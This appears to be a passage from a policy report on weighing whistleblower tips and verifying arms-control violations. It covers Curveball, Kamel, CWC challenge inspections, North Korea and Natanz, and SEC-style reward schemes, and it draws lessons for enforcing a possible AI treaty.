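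That October, a National Intelligence Estimate, the agencies' joint assessment, stated with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons. Earlier estimates had said only that it could have them. The change rested largely on Curveball, whom the estimate called "credible". The analysts apparently meant that his reports were technically plausible, but a policymaker would naturally have thought the word described the man himself.

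Around the same time, a German official told a CIA division chief over lunch that Curveball might be a fabricator. He added that Germany would deny this if asked. In December, one of the division chief's managers argued at a heated meeting that nobody had vetted Curveball and the CIA should not rely on him. The CIA's main analyst on the subject defended Curveball and largely won. The official who wrote up the meeting played down the manager's objections.

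The manager could not believe that a draft of Secretary of State Colin Powell's speech still used Curveball's claims. The division chief says he then warned the CIA's deputy director, John McLaughlin, and later mentioned the problem to its director, George Tenet. McLaughlin did not remember any such warning, and Tenet denied discussing Curveball with the division chief. The Silberman-Robb Commission was confident that McLaughlin had heard some version of the doubts, but found no evidence that anyone told Powell about them. Powell, who had spent days trying to remove dubious material from the speech, gave it on 5 February 2003.

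The CIA questioned Curveball in March 2004, a year after the invasion, and concluded that he had made the story up. Two trailers that American forces had identified as the laboratories he had described were almost certainly for generating hydrogen.

### Telling a good source from a bad one

Kamel's best credential was that his job had given him direct access to the weapons programmes. Curveball had invented most of the access he claimed. In 2003 investigators found that his office had fired him in 1995, the year he said its secret mobile programme began. The supposed designers of the laboratories had never heard of him, and travel records later confirmed that he was outside Iraq at the time of the 1998 accident. Western intelligence agencies could hardly have interviewed his supervisors while Saddam was in power, but they could have told policymakers that they had not verified his employment.

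Documents helped check the parts of Kamel's account that concerned past programmes. The IAEA told the United Nations (1995) that his defection had led Iraq to hand over hundreds of thousands of pages about its nuclear work alone. The CIA also had some documentary support for Curveball's account, since inspectors had found Iraqi military documents that discussed "mobile fermentation". These showed that Iraqis had considered the idea, but not that Curveball had seen it in operation.

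Questioning works best when the people who will rely on an account do it themselves. Kamel's interviewers knew the Iraqi programmes well. One of them showed him a document that somebody had supposedly sent to him, and Kamel called it a forgery and pointed out errors. This was a useful test because the inspectors had already decided that the document was fake. They were less careful when Kamel said that Iraq had filled "very few" missile warheads with biological agents. Ekeus suggested 25, and Kamel agreed. Iraqi officials had given Ekeus that number five days earlier, so Kamel's agreement added almost no evidence.

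The CIA could not test Curveball even this well. According to the National Security Archive, German intelligence refused to certify his information or release the original transcripts.

*Independent corroboration* of Curveball's claims was weaker than one might expect from the number of reports. Suppose each source has a 30% chance of lying. A hundred reports from one man still leave a 30% chance that the whole story is false. With three independent sources, the chance that all of them are lying is 0.3^3, or just under 3%. These percentages are invented, but they illustrate why policymakers needed to know that nearly everything about the laboratories came from one person.

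Three other people had each supplied one report on mobile facilities. One of them later retracted his. Another came through the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group, and Defense HUMINT issued a notice in May 2002 that he was a fabricator. But it did not recall his report, and within months analysts were using it again. It went into both the October estimate and Powell's speech. A CIA memo also said that American contractors had replicated Curveball's design and that it worked. Even a working copy would have shown only that such a laboratory was possible. *A Postscript on Mobile Iraqi BW Labs* (Aftergood, 2006) reported that arms control expert Milton Leitenberg looked into the claim and found that apparently nobody had produced anything beyond drawings.

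*What the source stood to gain* is a weaker test, because honest sources also want things. The CIA thought Curveball had lied to get permanent asylum, and the manager who distrusted him noticed that he became less helpful once he had the right to stay. Kamel also had much to gain, since he wanted to campaign against Saddam from abroad, and he presented himself as innocent of the regime's crimes. Fischer, in *Inside Saddam's Brutal Regime*, thought Kamel was almost certainly hiding the truth when he denied having met the CIA. But Kamel's claim that Iraq had no weapons left is somewhat more believable, because it was an odd way to win foreign support against Saddam.

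This is a problem for the asylum clauses that Rotblat and others wanted, because offers of asylum, like rewards, give some people a reason to invent violations. An authority that protected people as soon as they reported, as Vanunu needed, would have to keep checking their stories afterwards.

### Hearing what one wants to hear

The analysts who believed Curveball already expected Iraq to be hiding biological weapons. In 2001 satellite images showed a wall across the route he said mobile laboratories took in and out of one site. Analysts suggested the Iraqis might have put up a temporary structure to fool the satellites. In a memo, the CIA treated years of fruitless searches by UN inspectors as a sign that the laboratories were well hidden.

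Iraq had deceived inspectors, so these explanations were not absurd. But if both finding a laboratory and failing to find one confirm the story, no search can count against it. The Silberman-Robb Commission concluded that analysts had started with a reasonable hypothesis, came to presume it was true, and eventually required proof that Iraq did not have the weapons.

The same expectation distorted how governments interpreted Kamel's evidence. On 24 August 1995, Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee cited his statement when it judged that Iraq was unlikely to have a significant secret stockpile of chemical weapons. By June 1996 the committee doubted that Iraq had accounted for all its chemical weapons, and thought that substantial parts of the biological programme might survive. An earlier British inquiry learned that Kamel's defection was one reason the committee changed its view on biological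 weapons, along with missing growth material and Iraq's lack of cooperation. His evidence that Iraq had lied made officials more suspicious, and over time that suspicion outweighed his evidence that the weapons were gone.

On 18 March 2003, just before Parliament voted on the war, Prime Minister Tony Blair told MPs that Kamel had revealed a much larger biological programme and had said for the first time that Iraq had put the agents into weapons. As Common Dreams (2015) points out, Blair left out Kamel's statement that Iraq had destroyed them. Blair had some reason to doubt that statement, since Ekeus doubted it too, but he could have told MPs about it and explained his doubts.

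The omission is harder to excuse because the claim was already public. FAIR's *Star Witness on Iraq Said Weapons Were Destroyed* reports that Newsweek revealed it in an issue dated 3 March. According to Democracy Now!, the CIA called the report "incorrect, bogus, wrong, untrue". Newsweek also said that the inspectors had kept quiet about the claim to bluff Saddam into disclosing more. The tactic was reasonable in 1995, but it left the public with half of Kamel's evidence for more than seven years. Kamel could not correct anyone, because he had returned to Iraq in 1996 and died violently soon afterwards.

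Accounts differ on how far political pressure explains the American failure. The Silberman-Robb Commission found no evidence that such pressure had altered the agencies' pre-war assessments. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) objected that the commission's own report, some 200 pages in, described how the CIA had removed two analysts from their positions for "causing waves" about Curveball. The episode shows that an agency can punish people who question a source it has publicly relied on. But at least one of the analysts raised these doubts after the invasion, so their removal doesn't show that pressure shaped the October 2002 estimate.

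An authority enforcing an AI treaty could run into the same trouble if the officials who assess a whistleblower have already accused the country concerned. It would do better to have people with no stake in the accusation make the assessment, and to let member states see the full statement, including the parts that favour the accused. The authority would still have to remove anything that identified the source or explained a dangerous method, which would give it a chance to remove inconvenient material too. An outside reviewer who could read the original would make that harder.

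## From a tip to an inspection

A body that believes a report about a secret weapons site still needs the right to go and look. The most detailed right of this kind is the challenge inspection in the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, under which one member can demand a short-notice inspection of a suspected site in another. No member is known to have used it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has a looser power, the special inspection, which North Korea defied in 1993. The best-known private tip about a secret nuclear site, the 2002 announcement about Natanz in Iran, brought inspectors to the site, but they used neither procedure.

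### How a challenge inspection works

Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member state can request an inspection of any place under another member's jurisdiction or control. Private citizens can't request one, and neither can the staff of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which would carry out the inspection.

Where possible, members should first try to settle their doubts by asking questions, which the country that receives them has 10 days to answer. But a member that suspects something urgent may skip this step.

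The requesting state has to say which provision it thinks the other country has broken, describe the suspected violation, and supply "all appropriate information" behind its concern. Article IX sets no standard of proof beyond requiring members to refrain from unfounded requests. The information could come from a satellite or from a technician's letter. But the head of the OPCW passes the request on to the accused state, so a government acting on an insider's report would have to leave out anything that might identify her, even though those details may be what makes the report convincing.

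Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's annex on procedure, *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, the requesting state must also give the site's location, if possible with coordinates to the nearest second, which is about 30 metres on the ground. A worker who knows only that a plant is an hour's drive from her town would need help from someone with maps or satellite images.

The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council then has 12 hours to stop the inspection. It can do so only if three-quarters of all its members, meaning at least 31, vote against the request as frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. The accuser and the accused cannot take part. If both sit on the Council, 39 members can vote, and nine abstentions are enough for the inspection to go ahead. Inspection is therefore the default, whereas in Portnoy's scheme a report had no effect unless the rival power chose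 to pursue it.

The accused country gets at least 12 hours' notice. Other deadlines follow once the inspectors reach the airport or border crossing where they enter. For a site the country has never declared, those deadlines are as follows.

| Latest time, counted from the inspectors' arrival | What the accused state must have done |
|---|---|
| 12 hours after | Started recording vehicles that leave the site |
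| 24 hours after | Accepted the requested perimeter or proposed another |
| 36 hours after | Brought the inspectors to the perimeter |
| 108 hours after | Let the inspectors inside |

Most of the delay comes from a possible dispute over the perimeter, which can last 72 hours after the inspectors reach the site. With the minimum notice, the accused state may have 12 + 108 = 120 hours, or five days, between learning of the request and letting the inspectors in. Access to an already declared chemical plant can take little more than a day. So the delay is longest for undeclared sites, which are the ones a tip is most likely to concern.

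Vehicles may also leave unrecorded for the first 24 hours after the notice. After that, inspectors can check outgoing lorries, but they have no right to search people leaving or their cars. A chemical weapons plant is hard to clean in five days, and traces may remain in its pipes and soil. Evidence of AI research would be far easier to remove, which matters for the challenge inspection clause in the draft superintelligence agreement.

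Once inside, the inspectors work under "managed access", negotiating with their hosts over what they may see and do. The hosts can remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers, and limit the analysis of samples to whether particular chemicals are present. They can ask the inspectors to choose buildings at random instead of entering all of them. In exceptional cases they can admit only one inspector to a room. They may take such measures to protect national security but never to hide a violation, and they must make every reasonable effort to show that whatever they have covered is not part of one. They might, for example, lift part of a shroud or let an inspector look in from a doorway.

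This compromise makes it easier for governments to accept surprise visits to military bases. It also lets a cheating government use up the inspectors' time with disputes, and they have only 84 hours unless the host agrees to more. But their report must describe how much access they received, so it would at least record any obstruction. The Council then considers whether there was a violation and whether the request was an abuse. If the request was an abuse, the Council can consider making the accuser pay some of the costs.

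### Why nobody has used it

According to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025), no member had requested a challenge inspection since the convention took effect in 1997. Members had not used a related procedure for investigating alleged chemical attacks either.

The OPCW points out that its members have asked for other kinds of mission instead of challenge inspections. It has sent teams to Syria, Iraq, Ukraine, Britain, Germany and Malaysia under arrangements made for each case. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) considered Syria as a candidate for the first request after a gas attack on Douma killed about 43 people in 2018. A challenge inspection might have added little, because the OPCW already had investigators working on Syria.

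This explanation is weaker for Iran. In the convention's first years, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of having a chemical weapons programme but never asked for an inspection. Iran denied the accusations. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. May Request Chemical Weapons Convention Inspections* reported that John Bolton, then a US undersecretary of state, said Washington had made "effective use" of private consultations and had visited several countries at their invitation. Such talks may work with a country that wants to clear its name, but a country that wants to hide something can decline to invite anyone.

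Members have probably held back partly because they fear that an inspection would find nothing. An accuser would have to reveal that it knew about a site, perhaps exposing an agent or a satellite's abilities, and then wait up to five days while the other side cleaned up. If the inspectors found nothing, the accused country could claim that they had cleared it. It could also demand an inspection in return, and Russian visits to Pfizer had shown how strongly American companies might object. The longer members go without using the procedure, the more hostile the first request will look.

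Practical preparations are also incomplete. By May 2025, 51 of the convention's 193 members had not told the OPCW where inspectors could enter the country, and 107 had no radio frequencies on record for inspectors to use. These gaps could slow an inspection, but they would be unlikely to stop a government that really wanted one.

Inspectors may not learn everything they need to, even with long access to a country. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025) describes 12 years of "obstruction and deception" by Syria's former government. After that government fell in December 2024, inspectors interviewed experts from its chemical weapons authority. In August 2025 alone, they visited four suspected sites that Syria had never declared. Officials who knew about the programme had always been there, but inspectors learned much more once the government no longer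 controlled them.

### Eight witnesses from Sudan

Sudan is the most recent test of these explanations. The United States has concluded that the Sudanese army used chemical weapons in 2024, which Sudan denies. *US demands immediate inspections of Sudan's chemical weapons and warns of consequences* (The National, 2026) reports that American diplomats called for immediate and unrestricted access for inspectors. As a member of the convention, the United States could request a challenge inspection itself. Press reports from July to November 2026 describe sanctions, demands and requests for clarification, but no request for a challenge inspection.

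Former OPCW officials have also gathered evidence privately. The Leader's *No Seat in The Hague* (2026) describes their 32-page report, for which they interviewed eight Sudanese witnesses in Nairobi, including emergency responders and a health worker who had treated casualties. Two witnesses described a military aircraft over the Al-Jaili refinery, north of Khartoum, in September 2024. They recalled barrel-like objects and strange smells, and said that about 20 workers had trouble breathing afterwards. The former officials found the testimony credible as evidence that people had been exposed to toxic chemicals. They did not identify the chemicals or conclude that anyone had used them as weapons.

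Nobody can settle those questions without visiting the sites, and neither the witnesses nor the OPCW's own staff have the right to send inspectors there. According to the OPCW, its director-general told the Council in October 2025 that the secretariat "cannot initiate any investigation". His successor, Sabrina Dallafior, said in November 2026 that Sudan had still not provided enough detail, and she urged governments with evidence to hand it over, confidentially if necessary. The witnesses therefore need a government to adopt their case, and that government has to do more than repeat the accusation in public.

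allAfrica's *Diplomatic Setback At the Hague Fuels Pressure On Sudan* (2026) reports that Sudan's African neighbours left it out of their group on the Executive Council for the term starting in May 2027. This is embarrassing for Sudan, but it would make little difference to a challenge inspection, because an accused state cannot vote on one.

### North Korea refuses a special inspection

The IAEA can start a special inspection without a formal accusation from a member. Under its standard agreement with countries that have renounced nuclear weapons, it can seek one when the information it has from a country, including the country's explanations and the results of routine inspections, is not enough to do its job. An insider could in principle write directly to the agency, and the agency could act on the letter.

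But the power is weaker in practice, because the agency has to consult the country and get its agreement before inspectors can visit additional places. If the country refuses, the agency's Board of Governors can declare that access is essential and urgent, and can report a continued refusal to the UN Security Council. This process has no equivalent of the 108-hour deadline. The Board reaffirmed the agency's right to make special inspections in 1992, after the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme. That year Romania's new government invited a special inspection to clarify undeclared plutonium work under the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu. North Korea was the first serious test of the power against an unwilling government.

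North Korea declared in 1992 that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors took samples at its Yongbyon nuclear complex, and laboratory analysis suggested that North Korea had separated plutonium several times over several years, so it might have had much more than it declared. The United States also gave the inspectors satellite images of two undeclared sites at Yongbyon that appeared to store nuclear waste. Samples of the waste could have shown how much plutonium North Korea had made, and when.

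In February 1993, the agency's director general, Hans Blix, requested a special inspection of both sites. North Korea replied that they were military and had nothing to do with its nuclear programme. Blix's staff showed the American images to the Board, which gave North Korea a month to cooperate. On 12 March, North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The Board reported North Korea to the Security Council in April. In May the Council called on the country to comply but imposed no sanctions. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, a day before it would have taken effect. In 1994 it agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium production in return for two power reactors and other benefits, and the two governments put off the full accounting until much of the reactor project was complete. That deal collapsed in 2002 and 2003. The inspectors never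 got the access Blix had asked for, and North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

The evidence in this case was unusually good because the agency had its own measurements as well as images from a separate source. North Korea still complained that the agency was acting on intelligence supplied by an enemy, an objection that Portnoy's scheme would also invite. Better evidence would probably not have changed the outcome, because the Security Council was unwilling to force North Korea to admit inspectors and the United States preferred a freeze to a confrontation. Since then the agency has been reluctant to demand special inspections. After Israel bombed a suspected Syrian reactor in 2007, for instance, the agency kept asking Syria for voluntary access instead.

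### The announcement about Natanz

On 14 August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran announced at a press conference in Washington that Iran was secretly building a nuclear fuel plant near the town of Natanz and a heavy-water plant at Arak. The Council was the political arm of the Mujahedin-e Khalq, an exile group that had fought alongside Iraq in the Iran–Iraq war and that the United States then listed as a terrorist organisation. The Council wanted to overthrow the Iranian government, so it had every reason to make the programme look frightening.

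The group was right about the location but less precise about the site's purpose. That December the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, concluded from commercial satellite images that Natanz was probably a plant for enriching uranium in gas centrifuges. Enrichment can produce fuel for power stations or, if taken further, material for bombs.

The source of the information is still disputed, and no public evidence settles the matter. The group credited its own network inside Iran. Shahriar Ahy, an adviser to the exiled son of Iran's last shah, told Connie Bruck of the *New Yorker* in 2006 that a friendly government had passed the information to more than one opposition group. Other writers have named Israel as the source, and several accounts say that American intelligence was already watching the site. An intelligence service might well prefer to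 publish through exiles, since it could put pressure on Iran without admitting what it knew or how it found out. If that happened, Natanz is a poor example of citizens discovering a violation, because a state discovered it and used a private group to publicize it.

The IAEA could question Iran without knowing who was right about this. Its director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, raised the reports with Iran's vice-president in September 2002. They arranged a visit for October, but Iran postponed it, and ElBaradei did not see Natanz until February 2003, six months after the press conference. He found a pilot plant designed for about 1,000 centrifuges, with more than 100 already in place. Iran was also building underground halls next to it for more than 50,000 centrifuges.

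Iran's arrangements with the agency at the time did not require it to submit a design until 180 days before nuclear material arrived, so building the plant in secret was not in itself a violation. The inspectors uncovered the violations by continuing to ask questions. By June 2003 they had established that Iran had imported uranium from China in 1991 without declaring it. Swabs from Natanz then picked up particles of highly enriched uranium, which Iran blamed on contaminated second-hand parts. The agency later found that most of this evidence supported Iran's explanation.

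Iran had also claimed that it developed its centrifuges without testing them on uranium. The agency wanted samples from the Kalaye Electric Company, a workshop in Tehran that the exile group had also named. Iran refused for months and allowed sampling only in August, after extensive renovation. The inspectors found enriched uranium there anyway, and in October Iran admitted that it tested centrifuges with uranium at the workshop between 1998 and 2002. The agency reported in November that it had no evidence so far of a link to a weapons programme but could not yet conclude that Iran's programme was exclusively peaceful.

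The agency learned where to look from the tip and got most of the remaining evidence from its inspectors' samples. Iran's membership in the Non-Proliferation Treaty and its agreement with the agency helped greatly. No such agreement covered the program Vanunu disclosed.

The exile group's later claims varied in reliability. In 2015 it announced that Iran had a secret enrichment site beneath a Tehran suburb and showed a photograph of a heavy steel door. Outside analysts traced the photograph to an Iranian safe company's website. An inspectorate that had learned to trust the group after Natanz would still have had to decide how to handle the 2015 tip.

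### How often a tip would be wrong

Cheating may be so rare that most tips are false, even if the people sending them are fairly reliable. The inputs below are illustrative because nobody has measured them.

Suppose that 1% of states cheat in a given year. A tip arises in half of the cheating cases, and also in a tenth of the honest ones, through error or malice. Among 1,000 states observed for a year, 10 would be cheating and 990 would be honest. The cheats would generate 5 tips and the honest states 99. The chance that a state with a tip against it is really cheating is therefore

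5 / (5 + 99) ≈ 4.8%.

Once a tip arrives, the estimated probability of cheating is almost five times what it was before, but about 19 tips in 20 are still false. Under a treaty with 193 members, the authority would receive roughly 20 tips a year, and on average about one would be true. If it sent inspectors after every tip, governments would soon tire of the visits.

Now suppose that a second, independent signal turns up, and that it is ten times likelier when a state is cheating than when it is honest. A satellite image of unexplained construction might qualify. The odds rise from 5 to 99 to 50 to 99, and the probability becomes

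50 / (50 + 99) ≈ 34%.

The second signal has this effect only if it is independent, which further reports from Curveball would not have been. The dispute over Natanz matters because if a government had given the exiles their information and then confirmed their story from its own files, the agency would have had one source that looked like two. Commercial satellite images and swabs that the inspectors took themselves were much better checks.

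Better tips would help just as much. If honest states attracted a tip in only one case in a hundred instead of one in ten, a single tip would also raise the probability to about 34%. This is a good reason to favour reports as technically detailed as Vanunu's.

However, inspectors who wait for a second signal will miss more cheating. If a tip and a second signal each appear in half of cheating cases, independently of each other, inspectors will have both in only a quarter. This problem would be worst for laboratory research, which instruments seldom detect.

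An authority could instead match its response to the probability of a violation. A 5% chance of a serious violation justifies a written question, such as the one ElBaradei put to Iran, and perhaps a request for new satellite images. At 34%, a short-notice inspection seems reasonable if the violation would be grave, even though about two in three such inspections would target honest states. Members would need to accept that error rate before the first inspection, or they would treat every inspection that found nothing as proof that the accuser had abused the system.

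## Paying whistleblowers

Inspections work better when they start from good tips, but the people who can supply those tips often risk the most by doing so. A reward scheme pays people whose information leads to proof of a violation, usually with a share of the fine. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, runs the best-known one. In 2026 the US Senate passed a bill that would create a scheme modeled on the SEC's for reports of AI chip smuggling. Reward schemes need a violator that the authority can fine, so they suit companies much better than governments.

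### How the SEC scheme works

Congress created the scheme in 2010, after the financial crisis. The SEC generally has to pay people who voluntarily provide original information that leads to a successful enforcement action with more than $1 million in sanctions. Original information comes from a person's own knowledge or analysis. Someone who waits until investigators ask about the matter doesn't qualify, because they have not come forward voluntarily. Employees, outsiders and foreigners can all qualify.

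Whistleblowers in a case receive between 10% and 30% of the money the SEC collects. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) explains how the agency chooses the percentage. If the maximum award is $5 million or less, the SEC presumes it will pay the full 30% unless something counts against the whistleblower. For larger awards, it considers how significant the information was and how much the person helped investigators. It pays less to people who delayed without good reason or took part in the misconduct. In fiscal 2025, it reduced eight awards for delay and four for participation. Paying participants something seems sensible for AI too, because any of the six researchers in the rented office would be an excellent witness despite having taken part in the violation.

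People who want to claim an award anonymously have to file through a lawyer, and they must identify themselves to the SEC before it pays. This largely meets Portnoy's second condition, a safe way to report, as long as the violator has no power over the lawyer.

The number of tips is large partly because two people sent about 12,000 of them in 2025. Carlton Fields' *Is SEC Whistleblower Program Topping Out?* gives figures for the same two people in earlier years. The award totals for 2023 and 2024 come from Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Whistleblower Program Sees Dramatic Drop in 2025 Award Payouts*.

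| Fiscal year | Tips | Tips without the two people | Total awarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | about 18,000 | about 11,000 | about $600 million |
| 2024 | 24,980 | about 11,000 | $255 million |
| 2025 | about 27,000 | about 15,000 | about $60 million |

Advocates for whistleblowers fear that the fall in awards will discourage people from reporting. The totals somewhat overstate the change, because a few very large cases account for much of the money. One award of $279 million made up nearly half of the 2023 total. The number of people who received awards barely changed, from 47 in 2024 to 48 in 2025, while the average award per person fell from about $5.4 million to $1.25 million. The SEC also paid about $170 million in 2025, mostly for awards it had made earlier. Outten & Golden, a law firm that writes about the scheme, notes that the SEC listed another $218 million to $654 million in probable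 awards.

Even so, a potential whistleblower can't count on being paid. The SEC turned down 275 people in 2025, more than five for each person it rewarded. One successful whistleblower had identified witnesses, explained complicated transactions and helped staff draft subpoenas, but received no money because the SEC had not yet collected any. Under the separate American scheme for reports of tax evasion, the average wait for payment is 11 years, according to Mondaq's *IRS Whistleblower Program Reform*.

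### Suing on the government's behalf

Whistleblowers have more control under the False Claims Act, a law from the American Civil War. It lets a private person sue a company that has defrauded the federal government, for instance by billing it for medical treatment that nobody received. Lawyers call this a *qui tam* suit. The whistleblower files it under seal, so the company does not see it at first, and the Justice Department investigates before deciding whether to take over the case.

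If the department takes over the case and wins, the whistleblower usually receives 15–25% of the money recovered. If it declines, she can continue the case at her own expense and receive 25–30% if she wins. A person who sends a tip to the SEC cannot proceed alone, because only the SEC can bring the enforcement action.

The right to continue a suit without the government is valuable when officials are slow, overworked or reluctant to embarrass a powerful company. Harry Markopolos, an outside financial analyst, repeatedly warned the SEC about Bernard Madoff's investment fraud from 2000 onward, but the fraud continued until Madoff confessed in 2008. Private suits also discourage weak claims, since few people will pay a lawyer to pursue a case they expect to lose.

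The False Claims Act would be difficult to copy for an AI treaty. A similar law could have helped the Sudanese witnesses, who depended on a government to take up their case. But the Act works because the government has lost money and a court can order the company to repay it. An engineer who sued her own country over a secret training run would need an international court with power over that country, and governments are unlikely to create one.

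### Who exposes fraud, and why

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, traced how 216 cases of alleged fraud at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 came to light. Employees accounted for about 17% of detections, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the SEC. In health care, where *qui tam* suits are common because the government pays many of the bills, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in industries where such suits were not available.

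That difference suggests that money encourages people to come forward. But the health care group was small, since there were only 216 cases in all, and health care differs from other industries in ways besides the reward. Nurses and billing clerks may recognise a false bill more easily than most employees recognise false accounts.

Money looks less important in the stories of individual whistleblowers. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines a random sample from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American charity. The cases ran from 1978 to 2020 and covered 15 industries. For each case, Beri and Baker used press reports, interviews and academic work to fill in 58 fields about the person, the wrongdoing and what happened afterwards.

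They judged that at least 87% of the whistleblowers had moral motives, often alongside others. At least a third seemed to hold a grudge. Eight people, or 27%, had a financial motive, but some of them hoped to gain from their own organisation, as an auditor might by doing the job well. Only five, or 17%, were motivated by money from outside the organisation, which is what a reward scheme would offer.

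Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation, and whistleblowing damaged the careers of 43–57%. These figures are ranges because the sources did not always make clear whether a person had suffered these harms. Four people received death threats, including three who worked for private companies. At least 40% had doubted that anyone would act on what they reported, and at least 43% had feared retaliation.

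Beri and Baker acknowledge that their sample covers only well-known, successful cases. An employee who kept quiet because nobody would pay her does not appear on a list of notable whistleblowers, so the sample cannot show how many such people a reward would have brought forward. Only four of the 30 used a formal process that might have paid them, and moral motives would naturally dominate among people with so little prospect of payment.

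Some whistleblowers say that moral reasons mattered most even when a large reward was available. Beri and Baker cite interviews with 26 people who had filed *qui tam* suits against drug companies and who gave integrity, justice and altruism as their three leading motives. Whistleblowers have an obvious reason to describe themselves this way. Still, half of the 26 reported stress-related health problems, and many of them plausibly wanted the money mainly to make up for what they had lost by reporting.

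Compensation on that scale would require very large fines. Suppose a researcher expects reporting to cost her $3 million in future earnings. She thinks there is a one in five chance that the authority will collect a fine because of her tip, and she expects to receive 20% of it. Her expected award is then 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, of the fine, so the fine would have to reach $75 million just to cover her loss. These numbers are invented, and the calculation leaves out how long she would wait to be paid.

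Beri and Baker want AI whistleblowers to receive more than the SEC's 10–30%, unless the fines are large enough to make up the difference. They mention a claim by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that Meta had offered some of his staff $100 million signing bonuses. On the assumptions above, someone giving up $100 million would need a fine of $2.5 billion to break even. No realistic reward will fully compensate the best-paid researchers, so most of them would need another reason to report.

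### Do bigger rewards bring worse tips?

*Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) tested companies' long-standing argument that rewards encourage employees to exaggerate or invent violations. It used decisions by American appeals courts that made suing under the False Claims Act more or less attractive financially. Where the incentives improved, people filed more suits, the government investigated for longer, and a larger share of suits ended in a settlement or in the government taking over the case. That share should have fallen if the extra suits had mostly been worthless.

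This is good evidence about lawsuits, but it may not apply to tips submitted through a ten-minute online form. The two people who sent the SEC 12,000 separate tips did not need a lawyer's backing. The SEC can bar people who repeatedly file frivolous award claims, and it barred five in 2025.

A reward scheme can be worth having even if it makes the average tip less reliable. The previous section's example had 10 cheating states and 990 honest ones, which together produced 5 true tips and 99 false ones. Suppose that rewards raise the chance of a tip in a cheating state from 50% to 80%, and the chance of a false tip about an honest state from 10% to 20%. The authority then receives 8 true tips and 198 false ones, so the share of tips that are true falls from 4.8% to 3.9%. It has to screen about twice as many tips, but it hears about three more violations.

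Whether that is worthwhile depends mostly on how well tips are screened. Beri and Baker cite an economic argument that false tips do little harm to compliance unless they lead to penalties. If a company expects a fine whether or not it obeys the law, it has less reason to obey. A government that expected constant accusations and inspections would likewise have less reason to comply. They also cite criticism that only 30 to 50 people sift the SEC's tips, which in 2025 would have meant at least 540 tips each.

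Another worry is that payment discourages people who would have reported out of duty, because they dislike looking like bounty hunters. Beri and Baker cite a review of experiments which found that rewards make people more likely to report wrongdoing overall, but that the evidence is mixed on whether payment crowds out moral motives. They conclude that the benefits of rewards probably outweigh the costs. That seems right for corporate fraud, where few people would call an employee who accepts an award a traitor.

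### Rewards for tips about smuggled chips

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces US restrictions on exports of advanced AI chips to China, but it has trouble finding out where the chips go. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American research group, says in its *Issue Brief* that smugglers have probably taken hundreds of thousands of advanced chips into China. According to Mangalorean's *US warns of AI chip smuggling fueling China’s military push*, a member of Congress complained that BIS had only 11 officers overseas checking how buyers used American exports.

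In March 2025, an anonymous tip helped Singapore arrest three people over servers worth $390 million. Outsiders can also find violations. The Chinese company Huawei used front companies to obtain more than 2.9 million AI chip dies, the pieces of silicon at the heart of the chips, from TSMC. An independent firm exposed the scheme when it took a Huawei chip apart and recognised TSMC's work. IAPS calculates that if TSMC paid a possible $1 billion fine, a reward programme like the SEC's could have given the discoverers up to $300 million.

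The US Senate's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2026) would create a reward scheme at BIS. A person whose original information led to a fine could receive 10–30% of the amount collected. Foreigners could qualify, which matters because most of the smuggling happens abroad. BIS would have 60 days to decide whether a report was credible, and would have to investigate if it was. People could report anonymously, although BIS could ask for a name before paying.

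Unlike the SEC model, the bill has no $1 million threshold, so a tip about a small reseller could earn an award. But under the bill the government "may pay" an award, while the SEC has to pay eligible people, so a whistleblower would have less assurance of being paid. The bill also differs in barring awards for information that people obtained by breaking American criminal law, with some exceptions. It does not mention foreign criminal law, so an engineer who broke her own country's secrecy rules would not lose the award on that ground.

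Its protection against retaliation would help her much less. A whistleblower whose employer retaliated could sue in an American court for reinstatement and double back pay, but that is little help to a warehouse manager in Malaysia whose boss has friends in the local police. BIS could also share identifying information with foreign law enforcement agencies, subject to whatever assurances of confidentiality it considered appropriate.

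The money available for awards is uncertain too. Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement* puts penalties for 2025 at about $324 million, up from $16 million the year before. About $108 million of this came from the bureau's own administrative penalties and the rest from criminal cases. The bill funds awards from fines that the Commerce Department collects in its own actions. If that excludes criminal cases, a year like 2025 would support at most about $32 million in awards, even if every case had begun with a tip.

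IAPS recognises that the scheme would work badly against small middlemen in places like Singapore and Malaysia. They may have no assets in the United States, or too little money to pay a serious fine, so people who know about them would have little to gain from reporting. IAPS expects the scheme to work better against large server makers and distributors that do business in the United States.

More tips would also require more investigators. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress in July 2026 that its investigators already had more cases and leads than they could handle, according to Mondaq's *Export Controls Are Entering A New Era*. IAPS argues that insiders would supply better leads, with documents and context that save investigators time. Whether the scheme succeeds probably depends on insiders supplying such leads and on Congress giving BIS the extra staff it requested.

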